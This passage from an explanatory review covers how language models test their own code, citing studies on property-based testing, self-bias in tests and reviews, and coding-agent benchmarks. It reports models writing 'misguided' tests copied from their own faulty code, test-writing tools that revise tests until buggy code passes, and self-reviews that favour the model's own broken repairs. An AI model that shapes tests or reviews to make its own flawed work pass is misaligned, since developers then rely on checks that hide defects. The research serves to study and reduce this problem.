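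**Properties.** A property is a rule that every correct output must satisfy, and a property-based test checks it on many generated inputs. Tools such as Hypothesis, a Python library, generate the inputs and shrink any failing one to a smaller case. For the running example, a good property is that exactly one distinct value in the list is larger than the result. When the faulty program returns 5 for [3, 5, 5], no value in the list is larger, so the test fails even though nobody specified the correct answer, 3.

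A property can be too weak to reveal a fault. "The result appears in the list" is true of every correct answer, but also of the faulty program's 5. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a sorting program that loses some of the elements. Checking that the output is in order will not reveal the loss.

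A property can also be wrong. "Delete one copy of the largest number, and the result is the largest of the rest" expresses the misreading, so the faulty program satisfies it and a correct program violates it. Testing properties on known cases catches some wrong ones, but not all. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), models wrote postconditions, which are formal rules that a function's output must satisfy. Of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed hand-written tests, 9.6% proved wrong on additional generated tests, even though the hand-written tests ran every branch of the code.

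**Relations between outputs.** In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as expected. Adding another copy of the largest number to a list should not change its second largest distinct value. The faulty program returns 3 for [3, 5] and 5 for [3, 5, 5], so it fails.

The difficulty is choosing a relation that the faulty program violates. Shuffling the list shouldn't change the answer either, but the faulty program sorts the list first, so it passes that check every time. Choosing the useful relation also requires knowing that repeated values don't count, which is the detail the model missed.

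These checks are most useful when a single right answer is hard to define. For example, Naziri and colleagues describe tests of software that serves language models to many users at once. No one can say in advance exactly what a model should reply, but the reply to one user should not depend on which other requests the software is handling.

In **differential testing**, the tester runs two or more independently written programs for the same task and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. One test by Naziri and colleagues compared text replacement in the database ArangoDB with text replacement in Python. Given an empty string, Python returned an empty string, while ArangoDB returned a null value with a warning. ArangoDB's developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day.

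If a task has one right answer and two programs give different outputs, at least one program is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, because it contains no information about the task. For example, if two programs return 5 and 3 for [3, 5, 5], someone who knows the task only from the programs can interpret it in a way that makes either output correct, and both programs might be wrong on other inputs. In the ArangoDB case, the manual settled the question.

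A third program could break the tie by majority vote, but if two of the three ignore "distinct", the wrong answer, 5, wins. If all three ignore it, they agree and the input looks harmless. The method therefore depends on the programs making different mistakes, and programs written by the same model may make the same ones.

Another option is to decide beforehand whether to trust the program or the test. The system that Huang and colleagues built has a model write a program for the task, checks the expected outputs against it and rewrites any that fail, on the assumption that the test is wrong. This helps on average. For GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, this step alone raised the share of correct expected outputs from 46% to 54%, presumably because writing a program that calculates an answer is easier for a model than doing the calculation itself. But if the program contains the misreading, the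 step changes the correct test "[3, 5, 5] gives 3" to "gives 5". If the program were the one under test, the rule would be circular, since the system would keep changing the tests until the program passed.

### The Property-Generated Solver

The Property-Generated Solver (PGS), a repair system built by He and colleagues, is based on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A tester model writes five properties for a task, and the system turns them into checks inside the author model's program. It discards any property that contradicts the worked examples published with the task, then runs the program on 64 generated inputs. If a check fails, the author model receives the shortest failing input and the property it violated, and revises the program. The system repeats this for up to five rounds.

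They tested the underlying idea on 100 LiveCodeBench problems with DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model. It solved 63% of the problems, but for 87% it wrote a property that correctly distinguished right programs from wrong ones. On the 34 hardest problems, the figures were 32% and 76%. After the comparison with the published examples, the share of usable properties rose to 93% overall and 88% on the hard problems.

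With PGS, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 76.5% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 64.4%. The best competing repair method reached 73.6%. When He and colleagues added the parts one at a time, unfiltered properties contributed 1.3 points and the filter another 3.1. The filter relies on published examples, which are known to be right, so much of the benefit came from information that the model had not produced itself. In the running example, a published case such as "[3, 5, 5] gives 3" would eliminate the misread property, but "[1, 2, 3] gives 2" would not.

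The properties also missed about half of the wrong answers. Before the repairs, 25.3% of the programs returned a wrong answer without any error message. With the checks in place, that share fell to 12.6%. The share of programs that passed stayed at 64.4%, which suggests that the checks rarely rejected correct programs.

He and colleagues describe self-written tests as a "cycle of self-deception" and argue that properties break the cycle. To support this, they ran PGS with different models as author and tester. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved for the pair of models they tried in both roles.

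| Author | Without PGS | Author is also the tester | Other model is the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 31.8% | 40.0% | 42.7% |

The stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, was the better tester whichever model wrote the solution. Adding the two figures in the last column and subtracting the two beside them, as in the formula for h(T, P), separates this advantage from any penalty for testing one's own work. The result is 74.9 + 42.7 − 76.5 − 40.0 = 1.1 points. The same calculation gives 0.6 points on HumanEval, 2.6 on MBPP (a set of entry-level Python exercises) and 1.6 on CodeContests. All four results are positive, which is consistent with a small penalty for self-testing. But the self-tested scores typically varied by one or two points from run to run, so there may be no penalty.

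A small penalty is compatible with the claim that properties break the cycle. However, He and colleagues did not run the same model swap with ordinary input-output tests, so the results don't show that properties reduced the penalty. The filter may also have removed many shared misreadings before they could do harm. The scores measure finished repairs, so they depend on the author's ability to use the feedback as well as on the tester.

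### Property-based tests on ten large programs

Naziri and colleagues tried model-written properties on well-known software, including the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They used Claude Opus 5 with Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions for a coding agent to read a program's code and documentation, write and run property-based tests, and revise any test whose failure looks like a false alarm.

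The researchers filed 180 bug reports across ten programs. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet decided on 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. The researchers counted a duplicate only if the first public report came after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered it.

Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a tester can notice only with some idea of the right result. For example, the scheduling program cronie has a tool that lists when a job will run. A job set for every second day of the week, counting from Sunday, should not run on a Monday, but the tool included midnight on Monday in its list. The model detected this by writing its own 92-line version of the scheduling rules from the manual.

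This worked in large part because of the manual. In a sample of 500 tests, weighted to represent all the tests, about 78% of the properties came from documentation, which the software's developers had written independently of the model. A model that tests a program it has just written usually has only the task description, which it may already have misread.

Few reports were rejected also because the failures were checked extensively after the tests had run. A model first discarded failures that it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Unchecked failures were much less reliable. When two of the researchers examined 30 of these from Agentic-PBT, they judged only 9 to be real faults. For Proptest-AI, a simpler tool that writes properties from the documentation and never runs them, the figure was 4 out of 30. Most of the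 failures came from mistakes in the tests, including expectations that the documentation did not support.

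## How a model's own code affects the tests it writes

Coding assistants usually write tests in the same conversation as the program, so the model can see its own code when it works out the expected outputs. This can help if the code is correct, but if the code is faulty, the model may take the wrong answer from it. In the running example, the model can trace its program on [3, 5, 5], get 5, and write "[3, 5, 5] gives 5" as a test, even if it would have answered 3 from the task statement alone.

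### Testing with and without the code

Konstantinou and colleagues measured this effect on tasks from HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more official tests), MBPP, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use 139 Python libraries. Each model wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers discarded those that crashed or failed more than half of the official tests. From the rest, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest tests.

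The models then wrote tests for these programs. According to the paper, each model tested its own faulty programs, though a sentence about keeping one faulty program per task could mean that all the models tested the same set.

A model's tests detected about 25% of the faults when it wrote them in a fresh session from the task description alone, but about 14% when the conversation contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply. The table shows how many percentage points detection fell compared with tests written from the description alone.

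| Tester | Description and code in a fresh session | Code as the model's own earlier reply | Code, with a self-verification prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Average | 13.2 | 12.7 | 13.4 |

(For the middle column the paper gives an average of 11.7, but its five figures average 12.7.)

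The first two columns are nearly the same, so moving the code to a fresh session didn't help. Seeing the code at all seems to make the tests worse, no matter who appears to have written it. Tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

Prompting the model to think more did not restore the lost detection, even when the self-verification prompt had it write tests, answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and then correct them. Detection was still 13.4 points below that of the description-only tests when a chain-of-thought prompt had the model reason about the expected behavior first, and 15.5 points below when the model summarized the code first. Built-in reasoning made no obvious difference either, since GPT-5-mini used it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash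 did not, but both lost about 14 points when the code was their own earlier reply.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Claude Haiku 4.5 detected more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description than with the 7,789 it wrote with the self-verification prompt, so the number of tests doesn't explain the gap in fault detection. Line coverage doesn't explain it either, since adding the code to the description changed coverage by at most half a point for every model.

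Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than tests written with the code available, but still detected more. So models that were given the code often found inputs that triggered faults and then gave the wrong expected outputs for them. However, Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the expected outputs, and the wrong ones may not have been copied from the program.

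*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives more direct evidence of copying. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods from open-source projects, working from either the faulty or the repaired version of each method. In the paper, a test is misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, as "[3, 5, 5] gives 5" does in the running example.

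One of the faulty methods is meant to compare two pieces of text by their contents, but it reports a difference whenever Java stores them as different types of object. A model given this method wrote a test that required two identical texts to count as different.

With the faulty version in the prompt, 3.8% of the tests were misguided and 3.0% detected the fault. With the repaired version, 0.5% were misguided and 8.5% would have detected the fault. Only the code had changed, so the models must have taken many of their expected outputs from it. Taking outputs from the code helps when the code is correct, so experiments that give models only correct code overestimate how well they write tests.

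Zhao and colleagues also measured whether a model assigns a test a different probability after reading the faulty code than after reading the repaired code. They used three open models to score tests written by other developers' models. On average, DeepSeek-V3 assigned the words of a misguided test about 10% higher probability after reading the faulty code. Tests that detect the fault were more probable after the repaired code.

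The models that wrote the largest share of fault-detecting tests when given repaired code also tended to write the largest share of misguided tests when given faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. A model that follows code more accurately may also be more likely to carry the code's mistakes into its tests.

### When the code is right most of the time

In an older study, faulty code lowered the accuracy of models' tests much more than correct code raised it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models of that time, including GPT-4, write tests for HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a set of contest problems. Averaged over the three sets, 72% of the tests were right when the model saw only the description, 74% when it also saw correct code, and 47% when it also saw faulty code.

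On these figures, showing the code improves the average test only if at least about 94% of the programs are correct. The threshold could be quite different for current models, but it makes sense that correct code helps less than incorrect code hurts, since correct code adds little to a good description.

The effect on detection was smaller. Tests written from the description alone caught 69% of the faulty programs, compared with 63% when the model also saw the faulty program. Unlike Konstantinou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues did not filter out easy faults. When many inputs expose a fault, a few wrong answers matter less because another test is likely to catch the fault.

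The 2024 study also compared a model's own code with code from elsewhere. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered the accuracy of the tests by an average of 17.1 points when the faulty code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model writing the tests had also written the code. The paper concludes that models are less easily misled by their own code. But the results vary widely, and the drop was smaller for the model's own code in only 21 of the 33 combinations of model and task set, which could easily be chance. The comparison also measures accuracy across all the tests, and a model can write mostly accurate tests that miss the fault in its own code.

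### Keeping only the tests that pass

Many test-writing tools make the problem worse by revising each test until it passes on the current code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* studied this practice using 145 real code changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers added small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed on the faulty code.

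Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the resulting tests were misguided, and 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault. An ordinary tool would have discarded the tests that detected the fault, because they were still failing when the turns ran out.

In one case, a planted fault inverted a check in SciPy for a missing setting, so a normal call raised an error. The generated test required that error. The model could also see the code from before the change. In 99.8% of the misguided tests that the researchers could compare, the required behavior didn't exist in the older code, so it must have come from the faulty version.

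Between 83% and 91% of such tests still passed only on the faulty code at the end of the project histories the researchers followed.

### Removing the code instead of adding a warning

Since the wrong answers come from the code, one remedy is to hide the code from the tester. But many functions in real projects have no description to test against, so Zhao and colleagues had the model write a description from the faulty code and gave the tester that instead. The table compares the results of this method with those of other prompts, averaged over the models.

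| What the tester saw | Misguided tests | Tests that detected the fault | Methods whose fault was detected, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 |
| Faulty code and the description | 3.8% | 3.2% | 52 |
| The description only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 |
| Only a description written after looking for mistakes | 1.9% | 5.0% | 87 |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for mistakes first | 3.9% | 3.1% | 54 |
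| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% | 55 |

Adding the description helped little when the tester could still see the code. Telling the tester to look for mistakes was also much less effective when the code was visible. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that summaries and chain-of-thought prompts failed when the code was shown.

Some testers saw a method's name, its inputs and the code around it, but not the method's own code or a description of it. They detected faults in more methods than testers that saw the faulty code did. But many of their tests were guesses, and only 57% passed on either version of the method, compared with 81% of tests written from the description.

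A description written from faulty code can repeat the fault. Zhao and colleagues had two people read descriptions that two of the models wrote after looking for mistakes in the code. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318 descriptions, 198 gave the correct behavior and 48 repeated the fault. The tests detected the fault in 80 of the 198 methods with correct descriptions, but in only 6 of the 48 whose descriptions repeated it. Success therefore depends on the model's ability to guess what the programmer intended. These projects are public, and the models may have seen the repaired code in training, which would make guessing easier than for new code.

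### Judging code in the same conversation

Ratings of software repairs collected by Khullar and colleagues show that a model's own earlier reply does matter when the task is to judge the code. The repairs were for SWE-bench, a collection of issues reported in Python projects, and counted as working if they passed the projects' tests. Khullar and colleagues scored the ratings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a working repair scores higher than a broken one and equals 0.5 for guessing.

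The ratings put 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context (0.99), but 8 or 11 in the model's own conversation (0.92 or 0.89). Ratings rose more for broken repairs than for working ones, so they became less reliable mainly on the repairs a reviewer most needs to catch.

The layout of the conversation can't be the whole cause, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs presented as Claude's own previous replies. A developer who tests a reviewer on other authors' code could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

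The same bias appears in ratings of security risk, where stating who wrote the code typically moved the average rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the code to a new context before asking for a judgment. In their experiments this restored nearly perfect ratings, but in those of Konstantinou and colleagues, testers in a fresh session still lost 13 points of detection if they could see the code. The two tasks differ in what the model has to produce. To reject a program, a reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong, while a tester has to state the right answer, and the code offers a wrong one. (In Self-Correction Bench, too, models often corrected an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own.)

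Evidence that fresh sessions improve written reviews is weaker. Song (2026, *Cross-Context Review*) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts for talks, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors the review found. A fresh session that saw only the finished work scored 28.6%. One review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a second review in that conversation scored 21.7%.

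Starting a new conversation was thus clearly better than asking again in the same one, but perhaps no better than asking once. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which compares these reviews with reviews by other models, confirms that the remaining runs lack the model's raw output. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well the model would review its own natural mistakes.

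### What a tester loses without the code

Some faults are almost impossible to find from the task description. The USACO problem about cows gives no reason to test 200,000 identical cows, and Arbiter did so only because it had read the program's slow loop. A tester working from the description can try general edge cases, such as empty lists, ties and very large inputs, but it can't design a test for a shortcut in code it hasn't seen.

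The benefit of reading the code depends on the tester's skill. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it helped the experts far more than the early-2025 models. Newer models are much better at breaking programs they can read, so hiding the code from them probably hurts their testing more.

In those experiments, however, the model never had to supply the expected output. In self-testing, one session could likewise read the code and propose inputs, while another worked out the expected outputs from only the description and those inputs. Seeing the code would then help the model choose inputs without making its expected outputs worse. Konstantinou and colleagues did not try this.

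The gain might be small, since models in another experiment detected at most about 30% of hard faults even when given a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

Sometimes the code is the right source for a test's expected outputs. A team that wants to reorganize a working program without changing what it does needs tests that record its current behavior. Copying the outputs from the code produces such tests, though they aren't evidence that the behavior is correct.

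### Writing the tests first

The simplest way to keep the code from influencing the expected outputs is to write the tests before the code exists. Konstantinou and colleagues call their description-only condition a test-driven workflow, but the programs already existed and the testers didn't see them. The experiment therefore measures how well tests written from a description detect faults, not whether a model writes better programs when it has to pass tests written beforehand.

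Tests can still be useful when the task description is vague. On MBPP, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with three kinds of weakened versions, one with vaguer wording. Tests written from these detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together. For some models, they also did better than tests written from the original description alone, though not consistently. MBPP tasks are simple and their intended behavior is often easy to guess, so the result may not apply to a complicated program with a vague specification.

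Code can also influence tests written before it, if the model revises them while debugging. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), one agent writes tests before the code, keeps the whole conversation in context, and may later change either. It needs to be able to change the tests because some of the first ones will be wrong, and it shouldn't break a correct program to satisfy them. But the agent can see its code when it reconsiders a test. If its program returns 5 for [3, 5, 5] and the test's expected output is 3, it may change the test even if 3 is correct.

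It would be safer to settle such conflicts in a fresh session that contains the task description and the input but neither of the two answers. If that session also produces 3, the program is probably wrong.

Writing tests first, or in a fresh session without the code, helps most with faults that the model makes only some of the time. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" in one attempt may notice it in the next, but seeing a program that ignores the word makes the model more likely to overlook it again. If the model nearly always misreads the description in the same way, a fresh session will repeat the misreading. Even in the best condition that Konstantinou and colleagues tried, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults.

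## Coding agents and the defects nobody mentioned to them

In the experiments so far, someone asked the model to write tests, review code or look for a bug. A coding agent is a model that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Developers usually ask it to add a feature or fix a problem instead, so it has to notice for itself what the change might break.

### A benchmark built from later repairs

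Pytest, a popular tool for running Python tests, has to recognize folders of installed packages so it can skip them. A contributor changed it to look for a marker file that Python normally creates there. The change passed its tests and a review. But conda, a widely used package manager, didn't create the file, so Pytest began collecting tests from installed packages. By day 23 users had reported substantial breakage, and a fix followed two days later.

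*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark built from 212 cases of this kind in 35 open-source projects and four programming languages. Each case consists of two pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before adding them to a project. The first leaves a defect in the code, and the second repairs it, typically about three months later.

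The researchers started with 11,609 candidate pairs. Sometimes a maintainer had recorded which earlier change caused the bug, but for most pairs an algorithm traced the lines altered by the repair back to the pull request that introduced them. Language models then removed pairs that didn't fit, such as those whose repair actually added a new feature. The researchers also ran the second pull request's tests on the code as the first had left it, and kept a pair only if those tests failed.

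The agent starts from the code as it stood before the first pull request. It receives a description of the first task, which a model has rewritten to leave out the defect and the approach that caused it. Three kinds of tests then score the agent's patch, the set of edits it submits:

- Task tests check that the patch does what the description asks.
- Regression tests check that features that worked before still work.
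- Anticipation tests come from the second pull request and check for the defect that it repaired.

A patch resolves the task if it passes all the task and regression tests. The foresight resolve rate is the share of the 212 cases in which the patch passes all three kinds of test.

### How often agents avoid the defect

Eleven models resolved 60.7% of the tasks on average, but their average foresight resolve rate, the share of tasks they resolved while also avoiding the later defect, was 14.8%. By these averages, about 24% of the resolved tasks avoided the defect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest foresight resolve rate, 24.5%. It resolved 77.8% of the tasks, so it avoided the defect in a little under a third of those.

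The weakest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly better by that last measure, at 33%, though it resolved only 18% of the tasks. This is probably because a weak model resolves mostly easy tasks. Opus 5 avoided the defect in 45% of the easy tasks it resolved and in 21% of the hard ones.

All eleven models failed a case that took one line to fix. The task was to reorder two steps in a Python library that builds classes, so that a user-supplied function would run before a check on the class's fields. Users often wrote that function as a generator, which produces its values only once. In the new order, the first step used up the values and left none for the second. The fix was to store the values in a tuple, which can be read repeatedly.

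Agents did worse on defects that produce a wrong result without an error message. Their foresight resolve rate was 12.5% on these and 18.5% on defects that raise an error.

Patel and colleagues tested whether the agents lacked the skill to make the repairs by giving five of the models a description of the second pull request's task and the code it started from. The models resolved 91.2% of these tasks. Their foresight resolve rate was 19.9%, but comparing the two rates exaggerates the gap, because the foresight measure also requires resolving the original task, which was usually harder than the repair. The five models avoided the defect in about 27% of the original tasks they resolved. That is still far below 91%, so the agents' main difficulty was recognizing the problem.

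### Asking the agent to look harder

Patel and colleagues tried two ways of getting three of the models to look for unstated problems. One was a longer prompt with instructions to work out edge cases from the surrounding code and check them with scratch scripts the agent wrote itself. The other was a review in which the same agent inspected its finished patch with the coding tool's built-in review command and fixed what it found. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks resolved, followed by the foresight resolve rate.

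| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 77.8% / 24.5% | 84.4% / 18.4% | 59.9% / 17.0% |
| Edge-case prompt | 75.5% / 32.5% | 82.5% / 31.6% | 44.8% / 13.7% |
| Self-review | 68.4% / 35.8% | 69.8% / 24.1% | 57.1% / 18.4% |
| Both | 64.6% / 35.8% | 70.3% / 32.5% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

For Opus 5, self-review raised the number of cases that passed every test from 52 to 76, but lowered the number of resolved tasks from 165 to 145. The edge-case prompt had smaller effects, adding 17 passing cases and losing 5 resolved tasks. For Sonnet 5, the edge-case prompt lowered both numbers.

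The paper's introduction describes these results differently. It attributes Opus 5's 11.3-point gain to prompting, although the gain came from self-review, and says that popular code-review skills did not raise the foresight resolve rate. In the detailed results, the built-in review raised that rate for all three models, but Sonnet 5's gain was only three cases and could easily be chance. The claim about code-review skills may refer to other tools, but the paper gives no figures for any. On the reported evidence, review can help but often damages work that was already right.

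In one example, a developer working on aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed a bug in which cancelled requests released a connection too early, but the fix did not clearly distinguish releasing a connection from closing it. Opus 5 made the same mistake with the ordinary prompt. With the edge-case prompt, it avoided the mistake but made extra cleanup changes that failed the original task's tests.

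Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which failures the developer would notice. If a requested feature doesn't work, someone will probably find out soon, but the hidden defects in this benchmark took a median of 88 days to surface.

### Whose bugs are they?

The paper's full title includes the answer "They Don't" to the question of whether agents catch their own bugs, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Human developers first made each of these defects, and the anticipation tests check whether the agent's patch contains the same one. If it does, the bug is the agent's own in the sense that its code is wrong. But the tests would miss any mistake that only the agent made, and those mistakes matter most for judging whether agents have a blind spot.

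The benchmark also measures whether agents avoid a defect while writing code. The agents didn't have to write tests, and if they wrote some, the scores don't show whether the inputs were revealing or the expected outputs were right. An agent can also avoid a defect by luck, by solving the task in a way that never raises the problem.

The results also don't show that agents are worse than people. All 212 cases were selected so that the developers who wrote the first pull requests and their reviewers had missed the defect. Because of this selection, we also can't use the results to estimate how often an agent's patches contain a serious defect in ordinary work.

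*Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) comes closer to testing how agents handle their own mistakes. Each of the benchmark's 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, and every request starts from the code that the agent produced for the previous ones, so early errors carry forward. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks. This figure does not separate failures caused by an agent's earlier bugs from failures on requests that were too hard.

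### Could anyone have foreseen the defects?

A low foresight score is a fair criticism of an agent only if a careful developer could have predicted the defect from what was known at the time. The generator bug seems to qualify, since anyone who knows how generators work could trace the new order of steps and see the problem. The Pytest bug is a less clear case, because nothing in the task would reveal that conda leaves out the marker file. The agent would have to know this already or think to test in a conda environment.

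The researchers tried to remove unforeseeable cases, such as those where maintainers reversed a deliberate decision after users complained. But the model that judged whether a defect was foreseeable had read the fix and the discussion around it. Defects tend to look more obvious once someone has explained them, so the filter may have kept some cases that were unforeseeable.

Some pairs may also be mismatched, meaning that the first change didn't cause the bug. The agent would then have to fix an old bug unrelated to its task. Patel and colleagues checked the tracing algorithm on bugs whose cause maintainers had named, and 34% of its answers were wrong. Filtering by models reduced this to about 8%. A co-author who hadn't helped build the benchmark reviewed a tenth of the cases and agreed in about 91% of them that the first change had caused the bug, but didn't assess whether anyone could have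 foreseen it.

A perfect score may therefore be impossible. But unforeseeable defects can't fully explain the low scores, because the edge-case prompt described no particular defect and still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's foresight resolve rate from 18.4% to 31.6%.

### Agents sent to look for bugs

Other researchers have told agents to find and fix bugs without saying what the bugs are. In *Active-SWE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents lists of files to review. Each list consisted of the files that the real repair later changed, so it was certain to contain at least one known bug.

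SWE-sweep gives the agent a whole repository and no list. 杨 (2026), in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a Chinese technology news report, describes a set of 4,100 past bugs in 100 repositories. The benchmark's creators kept only bugs that a reader could recognize from the repository itself, for example because the code contradicts a comment or an existing test. An agent gets credit for a repair only if the repository's existing tests also still pass. (*PROBE* (2026) also covers whole repositories, but has agents report defects.)

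*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 web applications, each with one bug that appears only after a series of clicks or other actions. The agent can run the application in a browser and receives a request that names a feature, such as "board sharing and membership". The last two columns of the table compare the same agents with and without a description of the bug.

| Benchmark | Where the agent has to look | Best score | Without a description | With a description |
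|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-SWE | Listed files | 20.0% | 17% to 26% | 57% to 59% |
| SWE-sweep | Whole repository | 9.5% | – | – |
| SWEeper-Bench | Named feature | 59.0% | 35% to 52% | about 96% |

(The Active-SWE comparison used a subset of the tasks, which is why one figure without a description exceeds the best overall score.)

Even when an agent is told that there is something to find, its success depends on how much code it has to search. When Li and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 only the relevant files, it fixed the known bugs in 15% of the tasks they tried. This fell to 10% with 20 extra files, and to 2.5% with every source file in the repository. In another test, the model reviewed two mature projects with ten known bugs each. It fixed none of the 20 when it reviewed each project in one go, and three when it worked through a few files at a time.

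These scores underestimate how many real bugs the agents find, because they count only bugs that people had already recorded. Li and colleagues also had each agent write a test for every bug it reported fixing. In 75% of the tasks, all of Claude Opus 4.8's tests failed before its patch and passed after it, and a judge model classified them as reproducing real bugs. Human experts examined the confirmed bugs and found that only 48% of Opus 4.8's and 10% of GPT-5.5's matched the recorded ones.

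The same model writes the patch and the test here, so both can contain the same misreading. The judge is meant to catch such cases. Human experts who repeated its work on one set of results reached almost the same rate (68% against 69%).

### Seeing a bug without recognizing it

Yao and colleagues examined where agents failed in SWEeper-Bench. On average, agents found the right feature in 75% of attempts but identified the faulty behavior in only 50%. Few more failed after that, and 41% of attempts ended in a successful repair.

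Some agents never performed the actions that trigger the bug, while others triggered it but thought the result was normal. In Focalboard, a project-planning tool, a board that one user shares with another should appear in the second user's sidebar, but it didn't. Yao and colleagues followed four agents on this task, and all four reached the empty sidebar. Two fixed it, and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems. Claude Opus 5 decided that the behavior was intentional because the project's existing tests didn't expect the sidebar to change. Models make a similar mistake when they copy a wrong expected output from faulty code, but here the misleading evidence came from old tests.

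Agents also rarely tried the software as a user would unless the prompt told them to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser in 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. With it, both used the browser every time, and the success rate rose from 39.5% to 42.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 31.5% to 43.5% for GLM 5.3. Users may not give that instruction in ordinary work, so these agents would probably miss more bugs than their main scores suggest.

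### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

SWE-bench, a collection of reported issues in Python projects, provides evidence about more ordinary work because its creators didn't choose issues for their hidden defects. *UTBoost* (2025) explains that SWE-bench accepts a patch that passes task tests and regression tests like those in Foresight-SWE.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why wrong patches can pass the tests. The tests may never run the code that the patch affects, or they may run it without checking the behavior that matters. *UTBoost* used a model to write additional tests and found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted, all on 36 issues whose original tests were too weak.

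*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the average score of the tools studied by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers looked for accepted patches that behaved suspiciously, examined 30% of those by hand, and confirmed that 22 were wrong. Running all of each project's own tests would have missed 11 of the 22. Many suspicious patches turned out to be acceptable, so different behavior alone doesn't prove that a patch is wrong.

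The 11% is far below the figure in Foresight-SWE, where about three quarters of resolved tasks still had the later defect. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, since every task in Foresight-SWE has a known trap. The SWE-bench figure is likely closer to the rate in everyday work, but it comes from older agents and omits faults that the researchers' checks missed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also cites flawed tests and leaks into training data as reasons for dropping SWE-bench's best-known version.

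These studies all concern tests written by a project's developers. None reports what share of the patches that pass an agent's own tests fail stronger ones, which is the figure needed to judge self-testing. That share would probably be higher than 11%, because the developers knew the correct repair when they wrote their tests, while an agent's tests can repeat the misunderstanding in its patch.

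## Why errors in code and tests coincide

A test based on the same misunderstanding as the patch will pass, so the value of self-testing depends on how often the code and the test share an error. Engineers asked a similar question decades ago about human-written programs. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions then run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If versions fail independently, and each fails on one input in a thousand, any two will both fail on only one input in a million.

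By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also argued that a second version would make testing easier, because nobody would have to work out the right outputs. Testers could run both versions on a huge number of inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the two agreed. Language models have made extra versions easy to write, and the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with the idea again.

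### Twenty-seven versions of one program

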